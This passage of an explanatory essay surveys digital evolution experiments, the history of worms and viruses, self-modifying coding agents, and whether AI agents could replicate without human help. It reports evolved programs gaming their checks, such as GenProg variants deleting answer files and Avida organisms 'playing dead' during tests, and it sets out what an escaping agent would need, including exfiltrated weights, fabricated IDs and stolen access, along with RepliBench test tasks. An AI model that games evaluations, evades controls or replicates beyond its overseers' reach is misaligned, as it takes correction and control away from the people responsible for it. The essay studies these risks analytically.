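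None of these programs kept adapting outside the environment its maker had set up for it. But digital organisms don't always need a special machine. Sperl's programs copied themselves and varied on an ordinary PC, and Schmidgall's also adapted. Most random changes to raw machine code are probably fatal, though, and a designer has to take some trouble to get round this.

Accidents outside the laboratory have occasionally produced working mutants. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a corrupted copy of the CIH virus that most scanners missed, because the damage had changed a dispensable part of the code and left the copying routine intact. An error in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which live in small scripts attached to documents, and created thousands of variants. Many still worked because the viruses' error handling skipped the damaged lines, much as Tierra ignores a jump that leads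 nowhere. These were single accidents, and Iliopoulos and colleagues cite no case in which they accumulated into a new ability.

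## What has evolution inside computers produced, and where has it stalled?

The limits argument is that evolution inside computers is too weak to produce dangerous abilities, and the concern argument is that it produces things nobody foresaw. Both could be right, since a result can surprise the person who ran the experiment and still be weak. Digital evolution has surprised people many times, but it has also tended to produce a burst of new forms and then very little else.

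### Tierra's parasites and what followed

A single flipped bit produced the parasites in Ray's Tierra. The 80-instruction ancestor marks the end of its code with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100. If a mutation changes the third digit of 1100, both patterns read 1110, and the program's search for its end stops about halfway through the code. Ray explains that the program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, so its offspring are parasites with no copying routine.

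Some offspring in Tierra, called parasites, are 45 instructions long and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets any organism run its neighbour's code, so a parasite's search for a copying routine continues past its own instructions until it reaches another organism's routine, which then copies the parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions of a run.

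The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them, and couldn't wipe them out. A parasite's search for a copying routine usually reached no more than 200 to 400 instructions, so when hosts became rare, most parasites had none within range. Ray found that these failed searches counted as errors and moved the parasites up the reaper's queue. The parasites died, the hosts recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

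Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to parasites. According to an account in the archive of Ars Electronica, an arts and technology festival, an immune host doesn't keep a record of its own size and location, so it has to measure itself again before every replication. This takes extra time, but a parasite that runs the host's code loses its own record and can no longer copy itself. Parasites can get round this by measuring themselves again too.

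Ray found a 51-instruction parasite that could live on immune hosts. It had seven instructions of unknown origin where the 45-instruction kind had one. He tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against the same host, and none could invade.

Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine jumps into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. That loop overwrites the parasite's record of its size and location with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. In that population, shorter programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and then even shorter programs evolved that exploited those.

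| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | Runs its own routine, which ordinary parasites cannot use |
| Resistant parasite | 51 | Lives on immune hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own routine and takes over parasites' processors |
| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program beside it in memory |
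| Cheater | 27 | Captures control as it passes between social programs |

All this took about a billion executed instructions, and Ray had designed none of it. He told *Messenger* that he'd had no idea Tierra would produce so many types. The smallest program that evolved had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. In a run of fifteen billion instructions, one organism had a loop that copied three instructions on each pass before checking whether it had finished. Programmers use the same trick and call it "unrolling the loop".

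Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators, and that they arise readily in both models and laboratory experiments. A designer who lets replicators use one another's code should therefore expect some of them to stop carrying their own.

Tierra therefore supports the claim that evolution surprises designers, but each new type of organism was only better at getting copied inside Tierra, usually with less code. Selection rewarded nothing else, so the organisms gained no ability that would have been useful outside it.

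### Deleted files and broken simulators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and chose a "greatest hits", so the collection cannot show how often surprises happen. Still, they think the most common kind is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

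Several of their examples come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. It changes the code at random, and variants that pass more tests leave more offspring. When researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, because the tests only checked that no numbers were out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each variant's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, which left the tests with nothing to compare, and they gave every variant a perfect score.

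The deletion matters more for the question of control than the empty list does, because it affected something outside the program. The program didn't need to be sophisticated to do this. The variants were able to delete files, and the tests happened to reward one for doing so. This case is a good argument for the limits Ray had asked for on the devices that evolving programs can use.

Evolution also finds flaws in simulators. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to jump, some knocked two parts of their bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that robots would learn to walk round them, but the robots evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls. An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's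 original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

A virtual machine confines digital organisms only if its code has no flaw that lets them out. These cases show that programmers miss flaws and that evolution can find them even when no one is looking for them. But every flaw listed here gave an advantage inside the simulation, such as a higher jump or a better score. A mutation that exploited a flaw to run an organism's data as ordinary code would spread through the population only if it helped the organism leave more copies. A mutant that merely crashed the simulator would not spread, because the crash would end the experiment.

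An evolved program can crash other programs without any understanding of what memory is. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One was a neural network that had evolved to open with a move an enormous distance away. When its opponents expanded their model of the board to include the move, they ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game.

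An older experiment by Adrian Thompson gives some support to both sides. He evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but it depended on parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because of subtle electromagnetic effects. Evolution had used a physical channel that a human engineer would probably never have considered. But the circuit worked only at laboratory temperatures, and it relied on quirks of that particular chip. An organism adapted so closely to one machine may do badly on any other, which is a reason to think that evolved programs would not spread easily between machines.

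### The Avida organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. They can become more tolerant of mutations, but they can also compensate by performing rewarded calculations, which speed up their processors. To study tolerance alone, Ofria had to stop the organisms from getting faster.

He set Avida to pause after each mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while, as he expected, and then started to rise.

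This happened because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the test recorded no replication. In the main population, where the numbers varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues describe this as "playing dead" in front of a predator.

Selection can produce this behaviour without any deception by the organisms. Suppose two mutants both acquire a rewarded calculation. One performs it everywhere, so it looks fast in the test and Avida deletes it. The other also contains instructions that happen to halt it on the inputs used in the test, so Avida keeps it and its descendants multiply quickly. Neither organism has any representation of a test. Ofria meant to delete all fast replicators, but he deleted only those that were fast on the test inputs, so programs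 that were fast only on other inputs survived.

His first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then run faster. Since Avida tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, exact copies of a mutant that passed faced no further test.

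Ofria finally solved the problem by abandoning the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the real population and deleted any organism as soon as it would have out-replicated its ancestors. This removed the difference between test and normal conditions that the organisms had been exploiting.

The case is strong evidence for concern because ordinary selection alone defeated two reasonable controls in a small, closed system. To win, Ofria needed to be able to see every organism, know its ancestry and delete it at once. Nobody can see programs on an open network that completely.

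### How complex abilities evolve

Not running when given certain numbers is a simple trick. The argument about limits is mainly about harder abilities, such as breaking into another computer, which need many instructions to work together.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex features evolve. They focused on logical functions that an organism can perform only by executing many instructions in a coordinated way. When selection also favoured simpler functions, populations often evolved the complex ones by building on them.

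A rough calculation shows why that condition matters. Suppose a function needs 15 particular instructions, and each position can hold any of 32. A random sequence of 15 will be right about once in 4 × 10²² attempts. If selection rewards and preserves each correct block of three instructions, each block takes about 33,000 attempts, and all five take about 164,000. The real contrast is less extreme, since many different programs can perform the same function. Lenski and colleagues found that no particular intermediate stage was essential.

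*The evolutionary origin of complex features* adds two findings that make the process harder to anticipate. The first organisms able to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, although the function also depended on many earlier ones. An ability can therefore appear in a single generation after a long, unremarkable build-up. Some of the earlier mutations were harmful when they occurred, so a lineage can become temporarily worse off on the way to a complex ability.

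The same result gives the limits argument its best support. Lenski and colleagues chose an environment with a graded series of rewards, and most dangerous abilities have no such series leading up to them. A program that had half of a password right would make no more copies of itself than one that had none of it right. Random mutation is therefore unlikely to produce a break-in from scratch. It has a much better chance where partial success helps a program make more copies of itself, for instance if one small change hides the program from some virus scanners and another hides it from a few more.

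### Open-ended evolution and why it levels off

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms without levelling off. Life on Earth has done this for roughly four billion years. If a digital system could do it too, nobody could count on digital evolution staying weak.

Researchers do not agree on a stricter definition, according to López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*. Some require only that a system keep generating novelty. Others require that complexity be able to grow without a preset limit, so they need a way to measure it.

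The two main ways to measure open-ended evolution both have problems. Evolutionary activity statistics track how long each component of a system, such as a gene, persists, on the assumption that useless components soon disappear. But the researcher has to choose the components in advance, and the method misses cases where an old component takes on a new function. A newer toolbox called MODES measures several signs of open-endedness at once, but some of its measures make sense only in Avida.

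Digital systems have so far been disappointing by any of these standards. Taylor and colleagues describe the usual pattern as an initial burst of activity followed by a nearly stable state with no further qualitative change. Barricelli was aiming for "unlimited evolution" as early as the 1950s. He tried to get more out of his numerical organisms by making them play a simple game for the space whenever two tried to reproduce into the same one.

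Tierra's longest runs roughly fit the pattern. When Ray gave organisms processor time in proportion to their length, so that length itself gave no advantage, programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs 400 to 800 instructions long then took over within one or two million executed instructions. These communities alternated between calm and chaotic periods, but Ray never saw much longer programs replace them.

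One explanation is that the environments are too poor. In Avida's default environment, an organism that performs all nine rewarded operations has no further reward to evolve towards. Taylor and colleagues think digital worlds need a more principled treatment of energy and matter, and more attention to how organisms and their surroundings affect each other. An experiment by Ray supports the general idea. He put 20 sizes of program together without mutation, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, were left after 35 million. Other organisms are part of the environment, and the richer interactions kept more kinds alive, but without mutation the experiment couldn't show whether they also help produce new ones.

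Another possibility is that the experiments were too short. Ray's longest runs without a bias towards either size lasted 2.86 billion instructions, which would have taken about two days on his larger computers, at about a million instructions a minute. The quiet period before the jump in length lasted up to half that time, so somebody who stopped such a run after a billion instructions might have concluded that evolution was over. A run that has levelled off for good looks the same as one that is between bursts, so it is risky to treat a stalled experiment as proof of a permanent limit.

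More computing power would not have helped all of Ray's populations, however. Two died out soon after their dominant programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged, and at his usual rates a program of 1,000 instructions would average between 0.4 and one error per copy. He suspected that the long programs could no longer reproduce accurately.

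A third explanation is that the rules are fixed. Tierra's organisms can evolve new programs, but they can't add to its 32 instructions or change the reaper. Bedau and colleagues listed this limit among the field's open problems, arguing that a proper theory of evolving life must let evolution create new symbols and new rules for handling them.

López-Díaz and colleagues tested a version of this idea on networks of 100 on-off switches, each set by a logical rule based on the states of a few others. They devised a score that is high if a network keeps settling into different repeating cycles and zero if it stays in one cycle forever. Networks with fixed rules scored zero. Networks that occasionally changed between two sets of rules scored highest when the switches had few connections. But when the researchers made the connections more uneven and updated the switches at random times, these networks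 also scored close to zero.

This is only indirect evidence about digital organisms, because the networks don't reproduce or compete. The zero for fixed rules also follows from the design of the score, since a finite system with fixed rules and no randomness must eventually repeat itself. Such repetition cannot be what stopped Tierra. Its soup holds 300,000 bits, so it has 2^300,000 possible states, and no run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. López-Díaz and colleagues treat their score as one possible sign of open-endedness, not a test for it.

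### Language models as a source of mutations

Many random mutations are fatal, and the rest are usually small. A language model trained on code can reduce both problems, because it proposes the kind of changes a programmer would make and can write many instructions at once. It could therefore supply all 15 instructions in the example above in one step, without intermediate rewards. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this approach to Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 method that used language models as "intelligent mutation operators". Kumar and colleagues used the same approach to breed Core War programs in 2026.

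The best-known system of this type is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and others introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Its name refers to a 2003 theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Nobody built a practical version because such proofs are too hard to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests whether a change is an improvement.

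What evolves is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the program that lets it read, edit and run code. The system works in a loop:

1. It selects parent agents from an archive of agents found so far.
2. Each parent modifies its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agents, adds some of them to the archive and discards the others.

The archive is meant to prevent stagnation. If the system kept only the best agent, it could get stuck with a design that no small change improves. By keeping many, it can return to an older agent whose descendants may eventually do better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the archive as a growing tree of agents that explores many paths in parallel. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the productivity of whole branches, so an agent can count as promising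 because of its descendants.

An outside process decides which agents become parents, so these are not digital organisms in the sense used here. Whether such systems would keep evolving without people in charge of reproduction is a separate question. But they weaken the premise that evolution inside computers is too limited to produce difficult abilities. That premise rested largely on systems with blind mutation, whereas language models already contain a great deal of knowledge about how software works, including the parts that matter for security.

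Language models that write mutations don't obviously remove the other causes of levelling off. Tierra's language tolerated mutations well, but its evolution still levelled off, so better mutations alone may not be enough. A population of coding agents that faces a fixed set of tests can run out of rewards, as Avida's organisms do. Each mutation also takes far more computing than flipping a bit, which leaves fewer generations for the same money. A system that draws its new ideas from a language model may also stall once it has used up the ideas that model can offer.

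Developers have made the most progress in loosening the rules that govern how programs evolve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can rewrite their own code but not the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents, which its designers left for future work. Later systems, including Gödel Agent in 2025 and Hyperagents in 2026, also let agents edit the procedure for making improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls these systems "fully open-ended" and says they perform better across different fields. That description is generous, since researchers still disagree about what "open-ended" means.

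### Creativity against control

The more freedom an evolving system has, the less its designers can predict what it will produce. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a fundamental tension between creativity and control. They compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they discover a lot, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another. That society is safer but may never get the technology.

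Part of the difficulty is that designers of open-ended systems work indirectly. An engineer who wants a robot to walk can reward walking, but someone who hopes intelligence will evolve in a digital world can only reward something else, such as survival, and wait. The organisms that evolve may then pursue aims that match neither the reward nor the designer's hopes, just as humans evolved under selection for reproduction but invented contraception.

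Ecoffet and colleagues don't see that mismatch as simply a failure. They argue that much of what people value, including creativity, love and justice, would disappear as inefficient if everyone ruthlessly maximised reproduction. A system tied tightly to its designer's reward might be more predictable but much less valuable. Most work on AI safety instead tries to keep a system's aims as close as possible to the ones people specify.

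Experience with living things doesn't settle how much control is possible. Breeders have turned wild foxes into tame ones in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect creatures that have already evolved. But cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, failed to do so and damaged the ecosystem. The fox breeders chose every parent, whereas the toads bred freely after their release.

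Ecoffet and colleagues proposed experiments to find out where digital systems fall between these cases. Researchers could let a population evolve, split it into identical copies, run each copy with different random numbers and measure how far the results diverge. Little divergence would mean the outcome was fairly predictable. Researchers could also try to evolve designs of one kind without ever producing a specified forbidden kind. But Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations. Twenty years earlier, Bedau and colleagues had listed the predictability of interventions in evolving systems as an open problem.

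Since then, builders have made practical choices about the trade-off without resolving it. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets agents change their own code, but its fixed selection procedure keeps people in control of which agents reproduce. Builders who make the improvement procedure editable give up some of that control to get better results. Both choices are hard to judge because there is no agreed measure of open-endedness.

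In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought that open-ended search was too expensive to run in the real world, so they expected many of the near-term risks to come from agents that had evolved in a simulation and then failed outside it. That assumption no longer holds for software. The gap between simulation and the real world is wide for a robot, but a coding agent already works in the environment where people use it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, a 2025 system that rewrites its own tools while solving a software problem, with no separate period of evolution beforehand.

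## What happened when self-replicating programs reached open networks?

The limits argument also assumes that people can remove a program that spreads. Since the 1980s, people have usually managed to stop outbreaks of worms and viruses, but they have seldom deleted every copy. A worm runs by itself and copies itself from machine to machine over a network. A virus inserts itself into other programs and spreads when people run or share them.

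### The worm of 1988

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) traces worms back to 1982, when two Xerox researchers described programs that moved between workstations doing useful jobs, such as reclaiming file space and delivering mail. The program that made worms notorious appeared in 1988, and its author didn't intend damage either.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on 2 November 1988. He wanted to show that network security was poor, and he meant the program to use too little processor time to get in anyone's way. When the worm reached a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there and was supposed to leave if one was. But Morris worried that administrators would program their machines to report a copy falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction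 in 1991 explained that he had underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine.

If other copies contact an infected machine 70 times in a day, the one-in-seven rule adds about ten copies. These contact other machines in turn, so the number of contacts rises too. Morris had expected restarts to limit the number of copies, since shutting down a machine ended the copies running on it. But machines typically shut down only every week or two, and the copies accumulated much faster than that.

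The worm executed its code as written, and Morris still lost control of it within hours. A friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took captured copies apart and distributed fixes for the security holes the worm used. Many sites disconnected from the network in the meantime, which protected them but delayed the fixes. Most of the network was clean within days.

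Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. The usual figure is 6,000, but the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, has said he was there when people made it up. Someone guessed that the network had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. Spafford writes only of "thousands of machines". The cost is also uncertain. The court's estimates for individual sites ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

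The worm was fairly easy to remove because it ran on only two kinds of computer and stayed in memory, so restarting a repaired machine got rid of it. It was also hard to miss, because the one-in-seven rule, which Morris added to make the worm harder to kill, overloaded the machines. A worm that copied itself more slowly might have lasted much longer.

### Viruses that outlived their authors' interest

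Viruses from the same period did last. Brain, the first significant virus for MS-DOS computers, appeared in January 1986. Seven years later there were several thousand known viruses, several hundred of them well established, and the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. Spafford expected the problem to continue for many years even if nobody wrote another virus, because so many machines and stored disks already carried copies.

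Fred Cohen, who formally defined the computer virus in 1983, and others proved that no program can detect every virus without also flagging some harmless files. Practical scanners look for byte patterns from known viruses, so someone has to find a virus before a scanner can. Another defence computes a short number from each file's contents and raises an alarm if the number later changes. This catches unknown viruses too, but only if the file was clean to begin with.

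People mostly failed to delete every copy of an established virus, but they did much better at keeping viruses rare enough to live with. Several dozen new viruses appeared in some weeks, but few ever became widespread. All the viruses reported on mainframes were experiments by academics in controlled environments, which Spafford attributed partly to the tighter restrictions built into those machines.

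Some artificial life researchers wondered whether viruses were already a form of life. Spafford checked them against nine properties that Farmer and Belin had listed:

| Property of life | Do viruses have it? | Spafford's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Being a pattern, not a particular object | Nearly | They exist as electrical and magnetic patterns, though hardly in physical space |
| Self-reproduction | Doubtful | The computer does the copying, as a factory follows a blueprint |
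| A stored description of itself | Yes | The code is the template for the next copy |
| Metabolism | No | The computer uses the same energy whatever it runs |
| Interaction with its surroundings | Yes | They inspect memory and disks and alter the system to hide |
| Parts that depend on one another | Mostly | A divided virus stops working, but works again if someone reassembles it |
| Stability when conditions change | Yes | They cope with disk errors and many different set-ups |
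| Ability to evolve | No | Programmers make all the changes |
| Growth | Yes | Their numbers increase |

Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive. Some of his reasons would exclude too much, since biological viruses also rely on their hosts to copy them. The Independent reported that when the physicist Stephen Hawking claimed computer viruses were alive, the biologist Richard Dawkins agreed that they were about as alive as biological viruses but added "that's not very alive". Growth, stability and the ability to evolve all make a program hard to delete. By Spafford's account, computer viruses had the first two but could not evolve.

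He still considered them too dangerous for casual experiments. Some of the viruses in circulation had begun as harmless experiments that "got away", and even benign ones caused significant damage through bugs and unexpected interactions with other software. He compared working with them to handling smallpox or anthrax. "Self-reproducing code is easier to write than to control," he wrote, and he thought it irresponsible to encourage people to produce it in uncontrolled environments. Researchers who wanted to continue could build a computing environment so unlike any existing one that a virus would not work outside it, or study only existing viruses in known environments.

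The first suggestion is essentially Ray's virtual machine. Christopher Langton, who had named the field, gave a similar warning in 1990, writing that artificial life could have "devastating consequences in the real world" if researchers let its products escape into computer networks or the biosphere. Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues quote him in *WebAL Comes of Age*, their survey of artificial life on the web.

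### Has malware ever adapted by itself?

Plenty of malware changes as it spreads. A polymorphic virus typically encrypts its code with a new random key whenever it copies itself, so the copies look different but do the same things. Polymorphic viruses by a British author who called himself the Black Baron changed their appearance every time they infected a computer. The newspaper report on Hawking's claim compared this to mutation in biological viruses, but the resemblance is superficial.

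Copies of such a virus differ, but they don't pass on the differences that help them escape. Suppose a scanner misses one copy because of its key. That copy's offspring will have new keys, so they are no more likely to escape than any other copy's, and selection can't build on the first copy's success. A programmer wrote the method of disguise, and every copy passes it on unchanged.

Malware would count as adapting in the wild only if its copies inherited a change that helped them spread or survive, and that no author had written or programmed it to make. Spafford knew of no such case in 1994. Some IBM PC viruses had more than a dozen variants, but he attributed these to programmers who altered them to avoid detection or cause different damage. He also mentioned two strains of a Macintosh virus that interacted to form infections unlike either parent, but most of these hybrids couldn't reproduce,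 and he didn't count them as evolution.

In 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues cited only isolated accidents, and no documented case of sustained adaptation seems to have appeared since. We would expect this if computers copy files almost perfectly and most random changes to machine code break the program.

A small adaptation could have gone unnoticed, though. Some of the variants that Spafford attributed to programmers differed by only two or three instructions, and an analyst with only the finished code might have trouble telling such a change from a lucky copying error. A long series of unplanned improvements would be easier to detect, because analysts could compare samples from different dates.

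Spafford also thought that a virus able to evolve would have to be enormous, probably bigger than the operating system it ran on, and so couldn't spread to enough machines. But hundreds of Sperl's self-mutating programs ran on one Windows PC, which counts against this argument, and size may never have been the main obstacle.

### Ray's reserve for digital organisms

Programs evolved across the internet in the 1990s, but they ran inside a network of virtual machines. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) described Network Tierra, an experiment he planned to run on volunteers' computers. He hoped to set off a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of complex animals more than 500 million years ago.

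Ray thought that complex programs couldn't evolve on a single computer, because a program of 20 to 60 bytes that only copied itself would outcompete any longer one. On a network, however, the supply of processor time would vary by place and hour, since Tierra would use only what a computer's owner didn't need. A longer program that could find idle machines might gain enough processor time to make up for its length. Ray imagined organisms migrating around the planet every day to stay on the night side.

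He also hoped to get useful software out of it. People would watch the wild organisms, capture promising ones and breed them, as their ancestors had done with dogs and corn. They would then "neuter" the finished products so they couldn't reproduce. To make these products run faster, he suggested translating them into code that ordinary computers could execute directly. The virtual machine would no longer confine a translated program, so safety would depend on whether the neutering had worked.

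Ray relied on the virtual machine and hard limits on traffic to keep the reserve itself safe. He also proposed charging organisms for using the network if they overloaded it, so that selection would favour those that used it less.

Traffic did become a problem. The ancestor for the network was a multicellular program, in which several processors ran different parts of the code at the same time. Some of these "cells" copied the code, and others gathered information about conditions on other machines. If the information was too old, the organism requested a new report. In early runs, mutations damaged the instructions that checked the information's age, and organisms requested fresher and fresher reports. The developers changed the simulator to collect the reports itself and removed the age check from the ancestor.

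That fix is good evidence for confinement, because the developers could change the rules for every organism at once. The fault also shows that evolving programs can burden a network without attacking anything. On an open network, a self-copying program with the same fault would have kept sending requests until people found it on each machine.

Other faults changed the course of evolution. In tests on a local network in June 1996, more than 90% of the organisms that tried to migrate got lost, and the population quickly evolved not to migrate. To prevent this, Ray's group introduced an "apocalypse" that killed everything on a machine at random intervals, so only lineages that had sent members to other machines could survive. Cleaning an infected network one machine at a time may put similar pressure on a program that can evolve.

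Ray (1996), in *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, hoped thousands of people would take part. The tests that began that November used about 140 machines at universities and research institutes in Japan, the United States and Europe. At first the organisms lost their sensory cells, and simpler ones that moved at random took over. At the end of October 1997, the developers found bugs in the sensory system. Ray (1998) reported that the organisms had been blind to about 90% of the network.

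While Ray's system had bugs, selection usually removed the sensory cells within a day. Once the system worked, organisms kept them indefinitely, which suggests that the sensory information helped them survive. Blakeslee reports in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the first run after the repair also produced three cases in which a gene (a section of code) was duplicated and the two copies gradually diverged. Biologists think this process was important in the evolution of complex life.

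The project's first goal was to keep the specialised cells alive, and its second was for evolution to add new cell types to the original two. In early 1998 Ray said that no new types had evolved. He later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensory cells had split into two groups that divided their work, making three types. But Taylor and colleagues write that the project ran for about five years and ultimately failed to increase the number of types. Even if Ray was right, one extra cell type is far less than a Cambrian explosion.

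Work on Network Tierra gradually stopped. By 2000, Ray had turned to a different system, Virtual Life. The Tierra home page still describes the experiment as having "begun", but the last software release it lists is from March 2004.

None of these accounts mentions an organism that escaped, which supports Ray's claim that a virtual machine can confine evolving programs even when it spans a network. But the test was small, with around 150 machines whose owners had agreed to run the software. We can't infer from it how well people would remove an evolving program from machines whose owners hadn't agreed to run it.

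### Are decades without catastrophe reassuring?

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry finds the history of malware reassuring about feral AI systems, which descend from systems that people bred but now reproduce without human control. He considers computer viruses their closest existing analogue. A hacker with a new virus has an advantage for a while, but defenders update their protection long before the virus has reached every computer in the world. This contest has gone on for decades "without producing truly catastrophic outcomes", and Boudry expects much the same from a contest with feral AI.

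Boudry thinks that somebody will probably release such a system eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that it would be very hard to stamp out completely. So he gives up the strict premise that people could remove such systems and defends a weaker one, that people can keep the harm within bounds. He also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The 1988 worm lends some support to the point about parasites, because it overloaded the machines it needed and so hastened its own removal. But a program can destroy its host and still spread if it copies itself first. NotPetya, malware released in 2017, spread through company networks for up to an hour before it made the infected machines unusable.

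The absence of a malware catastrophe since 1988 does not show that the annual risk is low. If the chance had been one in 50 every year, the probability of getting through 38 years without one would still be about 46%. The record rules out a high annual risk, but it is compatible with a risk of 2% a year, which would be alarming.

Self-replicating programs also did harm. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long and at first doubled in number every 8.5 seconds. It reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, before defenders could do much about it. It carried no destructive payload, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and airline bookings. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. It stopped spreading largely because a security researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, without knowing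 that the worm would shut itself down if the address existed. NotPetya, released the following month, caused more than $10 billion of damage, according to a White House assessment.

These cases fall short of what Boudry means by catastrophe, and people recovered from all of them. But none of these worms had to evolve to do its damage, and an author's choices or luck did much to limit the harm from Slammer and WannaCry. The record is better evidence that society can survive ordinary worms than that defenders act in time.

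We can learn much less from this history about programs that adapt by themselves, because it contains no clear example of one. When defenders blocked a virus, a programmer had to notice, work out why and write a new version. Police could arrest the programmer, and many virus writers lost interest. A program that could evolve on ordinary computers would keep producing variants wherever it still ran, even if nobody was working on it.

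## Can AI agents now replicate without human help?

Ordinary malware needed a programmer to improve it, and digital organisms needed an environment that somebody had prepared. An AI agent, which combines a language model with a program that lets it run commands, might need neither. This possibility entered the old argument about escape in July 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems can already copy themselves. They argued that this could lead to what they call the ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They conceded, however, that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

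### What an agent would need

To persist without its makers, an agent needs a copy of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), hardware to run them on, money or stolen access to get the hardware, and enough time before somebody notices. Tierra's ancestor program needed the same things, but the Tierra system supplied most of them.

| Need | Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor | An AI agent |
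|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 50 bytes, which it can read directly | Many gigabytes of weights, often on a server that a company controls |
| Hardware | A block of memory and a virtual processor, both supplied by Tierra | Computers with enough memory to hold the weights |
| Resources | Free processor time | Rent, or stolen access |
| Time | 839 executed instructions for the first copy | Long enough to get everything else before anyone stops it |

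A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, which is more than a billion times the size of Tierra's ancestor. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes eight minutes. An AI replicator of this size would therefore spread far more slowly than the Slammer worm, but an eight-minute transfer would hardly hinder a program that had days to copy itself.

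Getting the weights may be harder than moving them. A language model takes in and produces text, which doesn't give it access to the file that holds its weights. An agent running on a company's private model would have to break into wherever the company stores that file. This obstacle disappears if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights.

Each copy also costs money to run. If a suitable machine rents for $2 an hour, or about $1,440 a month, a copy that earns $1,000 a month will run out of money, while one that earns $3,000 can pay for itself and one more copy. Unless the copies steal access, their number can grow only if they earn more on average than they cost to run. Stealing access avoids the rent but gives the machine's owner a reason to look for the intruder.

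An agent could avoid most of these costs by copying only the small program around the model and sending its requests to the company's servers. But the copy would depend on the company as a Tierran organism depends on Tierra, and would stop working if the company blocked its account.

### What the tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for the separate skills that replication would require. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, contains 20 families of tasks. (AISI's announcement puts the number of individual tasks at 65 in one place and 86 in another.) The families fall into four groups:

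- *Obtaining weights.* In one task, the agent has to copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength.
- *Obtaining resources.* The agent might have to open a cloud computing account, or get past a simple identity check with a fabricated ID.
- *Replicating onto hardware.* The agent has to install working copies of itself across a network of machines, and the test then checks whether a copy can do the same.
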